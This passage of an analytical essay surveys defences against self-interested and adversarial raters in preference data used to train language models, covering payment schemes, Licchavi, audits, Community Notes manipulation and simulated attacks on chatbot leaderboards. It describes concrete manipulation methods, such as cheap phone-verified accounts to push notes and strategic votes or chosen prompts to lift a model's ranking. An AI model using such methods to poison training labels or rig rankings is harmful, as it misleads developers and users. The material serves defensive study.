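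*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a payment scheme that tolerates far more adversaries. Honesty remains the best choice even when almost half the participants are adversaries, provided each participant believes that the honest ones are as accurate as possible. Roughly, an adversary who reverses every label cancels out one honest peer, so honesty pays as long as honest peers outnumber adversaries. If the honest participants are only two-thirds as informative as the best possible classifier, the limit falls to 40%. The theorem shows only that honesty is the best response, whereas Schoenebeck and colleagues also guarantee that the adversaries' effect on incentives vanishes and that honesty earns nearly the highest possible pay.

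Schoenebeck and colleagues have a second mechanism for tasks with a correct answer. It learns from one group of raters how labels relate to correct answers, uses a second group to infer the answers to new tasks, and pays a third group based on those inferred answers. Because it recovers the correct answers, it protects the data as well as the incentives. But the share of adversaries can be at most 1/2,700, and the mechanism doesn't work for questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

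The first mechanism doesn't need known correct answers, but every pair of raters must be statistically alike. A minority with different tastes violates this condition. The proof also doesn't rule out that some rater earns more in an equilibrium where raters use different strategies.

A bigger limitation for preference data is that these raters care about their pay and not about the trained model. They also treat every task the same way, whereas a rater who wants to promote a product would lie only about that product. Suppose such a rater reverses 5% of their labels in the example above. Agreement falls from 80% to 77% and mutual information from 0.30 to 0.27, so a rater who would have earned $30 loses $3. Anyone who values the promotion at more than $3 will lie. Paying ten times as much would raise the cost of lying to $30 but wouldn't stop a company with $50,000 at stake.

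### Bounding each rater's pull

Licchavi, the algorithm that Farhadkhani and colleagues introduce in *Strategyproof Learning*, is for raters who do care about the model, and it involves no payments. It learns a personal model θ for each rater and a shared model ρ for decisions that affect everyone, such as what a social network should remove. It chooses all the models together to minimise

the sum over raters of [misfit between θ and the rater's answers + w × the sum over features of √(δ² + (θ − ρ)²)].

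The second part penalises differences between a rater's personal model and the shared one. If the two differ by a gap z on some feature, the rater pulls the shared model with a force of w × z/√(δ² + z²), which never exceeds w, however many answers the rater submits or however extreme their view. The number δ shrinks as the rater answers more questions. In the researchers' experiment, w is 1 and δ is 10/√(1 + number of answers). Across a gap of 1, a rater with 99 answers pulls with a force of 0.71, and a rater with 9,999 answers with a force of 0.995.

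With plenty of data, the shared model behaves much like a coordinate-wise median of the raters' personal models. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is strategyproof if enough honest answers reveal a rater's preferred model and the misfit splits into separate parts, one for each feature. They do so by applying the earlier argument for the median to each feature.

Without the second condition, Licchavi isn't α-strategyproof for any finite α. In a counterexample with two features, the other raters resist movement much more strongly in one direction than in another, and those directions are slightly tilted relative to the features. A rater can then misreport one feature to gain on the other, and the gain factor has no upper limit.

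Preference data will usually violate the condition. When a rater chooses a warm, long answer over a cold, short one, the label depends on their views on both warmth and length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the misfit separates into a part for each feature only if the answers in each pair differ in a single feature, and language models rarely produce such pairs unless someone designs them.

For large populations, Farhadkhani and colleagues replace the other raters' resistance with a simpler quadratic approximation. Licchavi's bound on the gain is then never worse than the geometric median's and is sometimes better. If the other raters resist movement along one feature nine times as strongly as along another, the largest gain factor is 1.67 for the geometric median and 1 (no gain) for Licchavi. This holds when the directions of strongest and weakest resistance line up with the features. If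 they don't, the designer could rotate the features separately for each rater, but computing suitable rotations and fully proving that the approximation is accurate are open problems.

Licchavi also offers some protection against adversaries. A rater who gives enough honest answers gets an accurate personal model, no matter what everyone else submits. The cap limits each account's influence on the shared model, but someone with 100 accounts can have up to 100 times that influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore argue that developers should train only on data that known users have signed cryptographically.

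An experiment tested Licchavi by fine-tuning a small language model on 20 million tweets from 100 users during the 2016 US presidential election. Accuracy was measured by how often the correct next word was among the model's top three predictions. Licchavi improved the shared model about as much as a standard method that penalises squared distances, which suggests that the cap reduces accuracy only slightly. The experiment used real tweets and no simulated liars, so it didn't test whether the cap keeps people honest.

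*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a weaker guarantee for groups that each want the model to give their favourite answer as often as possible. Under its method, every group reports its favourite honestly whatever the others do, although it may misreport other preferences. The method limits what groups can gain from such misreporting in equilibrium, but this doesn't limit the damage misreporting can do. The result also assumes that each group pursues its favourite answer, which an adversary need not do.

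### An audit for malicious participants

Zhang and colleagues' polling mechanism for setting subsidies works in rounds. In each round, the planner picks one firm at random and follows two short random paths through the network from it. The planner then combines that firm's report with those from the firms at the ends of the paths, and adjusts the price slightly.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to discourage self-interested lies without the payments described earlier. A firm can't tell whether it would gain by overstating or understating its preferences, because that depends on the rest of the network. The planner adds to this uncertainty by sending the firm several descriptions of the paths, only one of which is genuine. A firm that judges each possible report by its worst-case outcome does best by reporting almost honestly. An optimistic firm would still overstate its preferences,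 and a firm that averaged over the possibilities might understate them.

Neither payments nor decoys restrain a firm that wants to wreck the result, so the mechanism also needs the audit mentioned earlier. The auditors are the firms at the ends of the paths. The public behaviour they check also depends on the private preferences of the first firm's neighbours, so one auditor's estimate is unreliable and the planner averages many. Checking the report against all the neighbours' behaviour would expose every lie only if the data contained no noise, and it would make collusion easier because a firm would always face the same auditors.

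In the audit, the planner takes a plain average of the auditors' findings, so one malicious auditor could report an enormous mismatch and get an honest report rejected. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case. A median might be safer, but the proof would have to change. The guarantees for decoys, payments and audits each assume one kind of behaviour, so they don't establish what happens when self-interested and malicious firms respond to each other.

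To audit preference data this way, a developer would need some public behaviour to compare with the labels. If a rater claims to dislike long answers but keeps asking for them when using the model, that might count as a mismatch. There may be no such behaviour to check for contractors who rate answers for other people.

### What a few trusted ratings buy

Most of these defences fail once unreliable raters are in the majority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a small amount of trusted work can make up for this. In their model, n workers rate n items, but only a share α of the workers are reliable, and the others may behave in any way. A manager also evaluates a few items personally and wants to select almost all the good items, with at most a small share ε of bad ones.

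When most workers are honest, a manager can normally rely on the majority to decide which ratings to believe. But if only 10% of the workers are reliable, nine other groups of the same size could each submit ratings that look just as consistent. The manager needs outside information to tell the groups apart, and the manager's own ratings provide it.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work required of the manager and of each worker doesn't have to grow with n. If a share β of the items are good, the manager needs about 1/(βε²) ratings, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If half the items are good and ε is 10%, this expression equals 200, whether there are 1,000 items or a million. Halving ε multiplies the manager's work by about four and each worker's by about 16.

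This also helps with strategic raters, because the developer can count everyone who might lie as unreliable without knowing why they would lie. In the earlier example, with 50 adversaries and 300 exaggerators among 1,000 raters, α would be 65%. The guarantee would still apply with 800 exaggerators, although each rater would have to do more work.

But the method doesn't give raters an incentive to be honest. It needs a group of workers who are reliable for reasons outside the model, and if those workers start to respond to incentives, α may fall to zero. The manager's judgement also defines what counts as good. That seems reasonable for checking whether a summary is accurate, but if raters disagree about politics, trusted ratings could replace the range of opinion that the developer wanted to collect.

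### The missing guarantee

The designs protect against different combinations of behaviour, and each relies on something that preference data may not provide.

| Design | What self-interested raters want | Protection against adversaries | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliaz's procedure | A particular outcome | Outcome stays acceptable if fewer than n/2 − 1 are faulty | Raters who know one another's preferences |
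| Schoenebeck and colleagues' payments | Money | Honesty still pays if adversaries are below 1/900 | Raters who are statistically alike |
| Licchavi | A shared model close to their own | A cap on each account's pull | Data that separates the features |
| Zhang and colleagues' polling | A higher payoff | An audit of individual reports | Public behaviour and auditors who don't collude |
| Steinhardt and colleagues' method | Not modelled | Works even if most raters are unreliable | A trusted manager and some reliable raters |

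A developer training a model on pairwise comparisons would want two limits to hold at the same time. The first caps what raters who care about the model can gain by lying, whatever adversaries submit. The second caps the damage adversaries can do once those raters have responded to them. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs has the first kind of limit if the model's features can vary independently. Mandal and colleagues' training methods have the second kind only if everyone except the adversary is honest.

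Running one method after the other wouldn't necessarily give both limits. If the developer first drops the records that fit worst, raters can also influence which records remain, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof doesn't account for that. Keeping all the records preserves the proof's limit on gains from misreporting but leaves the adversary's labels in the data.

An and Du suggest changing the data collection and the aggregation rule together, for example by asking raters for more than a choice between two answers and by modelling their differences explicitly. They list the choice of incentives, sampling and aggregation for such a system as an open problem. None of the designs above comes with a proof of both limits when raters care about the model, its features involve trade-offs, and colluding adversaries supply a fixed share of the comparisons.

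## Which kind of rater do real rating systems face, and which defence follows?

Each of these designs assumes a particular mix of honest, self-interested and adversarial raters, so a developer has to find out which mix it faces. Much of the public evidence comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm learns from these ratings which notes to show. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can look for manipulation and rerun the algorithm with false ratings added.

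The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The system shows a note if the helpfulness term is above about 0.40. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for that support and the helpfulness term stays low. A note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree.

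### What people have done

Journalists have documented some manipulation of Community Notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes users who worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts. They seem to have made notes disappear at an unusual rate from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others in the party. Nobody knows who organised the effort. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports at least 20 cases in which two Telegram channels urged subscribers to rate notes under the channels' own posts as unhelpful.

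Notes can also fail without an attack. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false claim from 2026 that a candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. About 50 notes corrected it, but X showed none of them because the raters didn't agree. Anyone who looked only at the outcome might have suspected an attack.

The best evidence that raters respond to incentives comes from a rule change. In September 2022, the programme began scoring raters on how often they matched the final verdict on a note, and new members needed a high enough score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed there moved closer to the centre. Relative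 to other raters, minority raters also cut the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points.

Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a favourable rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a rater submits

report = w × own judgement + (1 − w) × expected verdict.

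A rater who privately gives a note 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and puts a weight w of 0.6 on their own opinion reports 0.44. These raters are self-interested, but they want standing on the platform rather than a particular verdict.

The evidence is observational, and X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could be a good sign if raters had become less partisan, but that would not explain the retreat from controversial notes as easily.

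### What simulated raters could do

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions.

The researchers then added raters who marked down every helpful note they saw, without coordinating. When these raters made up about 12% of the crowd, they stopped all helpful notes from appearing. The algorithm filters out raters who match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. This filter caught most of the bad raters while they were rare, but at that share they shifted the verdicts enough to pass it.

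Raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the crowd to suppress all of that side's helpful notes. The share of that side's notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, attackers making up as little as 5% of the crowd could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

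Someone who wants to influence a single note needs far fewer accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, tested this offline on real data. If an attacker's accounts have rating histories that make them look politically diverse, their agreement looks like a genuine consensus. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings. No note that the algorithm already classed as unhelpful could be moved with so few.

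Selvam and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone-verified accounts at $3 each a month. The estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously correlated ratings, and a note that appears by mistake attracts new ratings that may remove it.

X has since added a defence based on this work. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose to be asked, so if X asked 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost roughly $3,000.

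Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the algorithm instead. They multiply the helpfulness term by a weight for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint. Raters with low weights have less influence on the scores.

One test used 45 million real ratings with simulated attacks added. Replacing the ratings of 1,000 active raters with partisan, random or always-favourable ones lowered those raters' average weight to 0.475, compared with 1.0 for honest raters. A second simulated attack used 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters. It kept their genuine rating histories but had each group give the lowest rating to good notes from the other side.

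The attacks moved the notes' scores 8% to 39% less under the new method than under the existing one. Those percentages are for squared distances, so the typical distance fell by about 22% at best. The gain is modest because these attackers had earned normal weights before they lied. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately build up a reputation and then use it against a few targets.

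### Votes on chatbots

Public leaderboards rank language models by showing people two anonymous answers to a prompt and asking which is better. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so they work much like the reward models described earlier. Companies have a stake in the rankings.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on more than 100,000 stored votes from the leaderboard LMArena. They didn't try any of them on the live site, so the results show what manipulation could achieve but not what companies do. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places out of 55. Many of these votes didn't involve the favoured model, because a false vote for the weaker of two rivals can help a third model, as with the Borda count.

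Voters need to recognise a model to favour it. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models from their answers with over 80% precision, so hiding models' names gives limited protection.

A supporter can raise a model's ranking without casting false votes, by choosing prompts that suit the model and then voting honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added votes on prompts in Hungarian, its best language relative to its rivals. Neither a rule that makes honest voting each rater's best choice nor a filter for flipped labels would prevent this. The leaderboard would have to control the mix of prompts, for example by giving each group of prompts a fixed weight.

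Companies can also submit extra models that drag down a rival's score. Combining this with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places. Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models, which reduced the largest gain from extra models alone from 15 places to 8 but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so a shift that took 10,000 votes in the test might take 500,000 there.

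### Feedback used for training

A leaderboard vote has the same form as a training comparison, so a developer who trained on open votes would probably inherit these weaknesses. But the fact that people can manipulate a leaderboard is only weak evidence of how often they manipulate the ratings that chatbot developers collect from their own users. To measure that, researchers would need the kind of access that X gives to Community Notes data.

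Experiments with paid raters mostly address a different motive, the temptation to save effort. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied people paid to compare answers. The company hides some "golden" questions among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to raters who do well on them. The golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like all the others. In the experiments, they revealed careless work better than the traditional check, a question that tells people which answer to pick. These raters had nothing to gain from how the trained model turned out, so the results don't show whether a bonus would stop raters with such a stake from misreporting.

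In the laboratory votes by Louis and colleagues, people had a stake in the result and most exaggerated, but they were choosing a number, not training a model. A closer test would be to promise some raters extra money if the trained model came out warmer, then compare their labels under different aggregation rules.

### Why one label is not enough

Suppose 970 honest raters split 70–30 in favour of answer A over answer B. Another 20 raters falsely report B out of self-interest, and 10 adversaries do the same. B then receives 321 reports, of which 291 are honest and 30 are false. No one can tell from a report alone whether the rater who sent it was honest, self-interested or adversarial.

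Even honest labels are ambiguous. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that if raters must choose A or B, it is impossible to tell from the labels how many saw no real difference. When 70 of 100 raters pick A, perhaps 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B, or perhaps 40 prefer A and the other 60 toss a coin. The developer could distinguish these cases by adding a "tie" button. Similarly, to distinguish raters' motives, the developer has to collect the data in a way that makes different motives produce different labels.

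The direction of a label can also be misleading. In Community Notes, the helpfulness term is in effect the height, at the political centre, of a line fitted through a note's ratings. If the note's supporters are all on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the line and raise it at the centre. Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating can therefore raise a note's score in rare cases, so someone promoting a note could rate against it.

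**Changing the rule or the payment.** Suppose the developer switches from the mean to the median on the 0-to-10 tone scale and tells the raters. An honest rater whose ideal point is 6 reports 6 both times. A self-interested rater with the same ideal point reports 10 under the mean and 6 under the median. A company that wants the warmest possible model reports 10 both times, but so does an honest rater whose ideal point is 10.

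The switch can therefore expose exaggeration, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a sincere extremist. Changing the payment may help more. If a larger bonus for accuracy on golden questions changes a rater's labels, that rater is responding to incentives. If the labels stay the same, the rater may be an adversary or may have been honest already. Random assignment matters because a change in the questions or the pool of raters could otherwise look like a response to the money, as it might in the Community Notes data.

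Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking for voters whose votes always improve one model's rank, since honest votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects. This can distinguish someone with a target from someone who clicks at random, but not a self-interested fan from a hired attacker, because both favour a particular model. An attacker can also avoid detection by lying on only some votes.

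Social Media Today reports that when X detects abnormal correlations between raters, it stops those ratings from helping a note to appear. An attacker who reuses accounts on many notes becomes easier to spot. But people who share a political outlook also rate alike, so the test has to look for more agreement than their viewpoints would explain. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, find that a small group of very active contributors has an outsized effect on the system. These contributors may simply be enthusiasts, so high activity isn't proof of manipulation either.

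Coordination is also limited evidence of motive. The subscribers who followed a Telegram channel's instructions may have been ordinary partisans who would stop if false ratings left them worse off, while the channel's owner might continue anyway.

### Does blending in make an attacker harmless?

Perhaps the diagnosis matters less than it seems, if an attacker has to behave almost honestly to avoid detection. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument for a system in which raters score an agent's actions. From time to time, the system compares the scores with an independent check, such as whether the agent broke a safety rule, and updates each rater's influence:

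new weight = old weight × exp(−η × distance between the rater's score and the check),

where η sets how quickly the system loses trust.

Let σ be the average error of the check. A truthful rater is σ away from the check on average. A rater whose scores are b away from the truth on average must be at least b − σ away from the check on average, because the check itself is σ away from the truth on average. To keep as much weight as a truthful rater, an attacker needs b − σ ≤ σ, or b ≤ 2σ. An attacker who exceeds this limit loses influence exponentially fast.

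Ghasemi and Crowley's method doesn't need an honest majority, unlike a median. In simulations where 80% of the raters were biased, it still learned the right behaviour, while methods that rely on the majority failed. It also failed when all the raters were biased.

The conclusion that a surviving attacker is effectively harmless needs much stronger assumptions. The check has to be right on average, and the attacker must not be able to corrupt it or predict where it will apply. In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid with lava to avoid and a worthless "candy" square that biased raters praise. The check covers only the lava, and it catches these raters because they also play down the lava's danger. An attacker who told the truth about lava and lied only about the candy would have passed every check.

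The limit also applies only to the average size of an attacker's lies, so an attacker can answer most questions accurately and tell large lies on the few that matter, as under Hao and Duan's scheme. The proof treats honest raters as perfectly accurate, but real ones make mistakes, which gives a careful attacker more room to lie.

Small lies can also be enough. If two answers are really worth 6 and 5.5, adding 1 point to the worse one reverses their order. With σ at 0.5, the bound allows an average lie of that size. Reinforcement learning could then turn the small false lead into a large change in behaviour. An attacker who needs to succeed only once may not mind losing all influence afterwards, especially if new accounts are easy to create.

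I think the argument is strongest for frequent, unpredictable checks on factual questions. It is of little use on matters of taste, where Ghasemi and Crowley's hand-written rules can't give an independent answer.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A developer who treats dissent as an attack deletes honest minority views. In the example with 321 reports for B, discarding them all would remove almost ten honest reports for every false one. Even before any reports are deleted, raters who expect a penalty for disagreeing may conform or avoid disputed questions, as they seem to have done on Community Notes.

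Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are given their viewpoint, rather than by how often they match the verdict. A rater who always disagrees with the majority in the same way would keep full influence. On Community Notes data, this weighting cut the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by 6%.

Goyal and colleagues object to this kind of weighting because a rater who votes purely on party lines is also highly predictable. Improving the predictions doesn't resolve this problem, since a consistent liar is easy to predict. Their own method gives such a rater less weight, but it could also penalise an expert who spots a flaw that others miss, at least until the others agree. Each proposal therefore reduces one kind of misdiagnosis but risks the other.

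Defences designed for self-interested raters, such as accuracy bonuses and strategyproof rules, don't deter attackers because they don't change what attackers want. Sampling might add $3,000 to the cost of a false note, which is small for a well-funded campaign, but it still helps because it also limits what the attacker can do.

One of the two errors is easier to notice than the other. Truong and colleagues point out that a sudden fall in the number of notes published for one side could reveal targeted suppression, if someone outside the system can tell which notes belong to which side. Views that people have stopped expressing leave no such trace in the labels, so a developer would have to ask raters privately or compare them with a group that faces no penalty.

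Where the labels can't settle the question, the circumstances in which people rate are often a better guide:

| Circumstances | Likely problem | Defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | Saving effort, or pleasing whoever checks the work | Bonuses tied to hidden golden questions, with no penalty for dissent on matters of taste | An outsider pays them more |
| Open public voting | Sincere partisans mixed with exaggerators and organised campaigns | Ratings from a random sample of people, a fixed mix of prompts, and a rule that limits gains from exaggeration | Too few of those asked reply |
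| Interested organisations | A goal worth more than any bonus or fine | No ratings of their own or rivals' products, and a cap on the influence of linked accounts | Hidden links |
| Anonymous accounts | One party behind many accounts | Identity checks, a single vote for accounts that move together, and training that tolerates false labels | Honest people who can't safely identify themselves are shut out |

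Many developers will have data from several of these sources. They can apply a separate defence to each only if they record each label's source before pooling the data.
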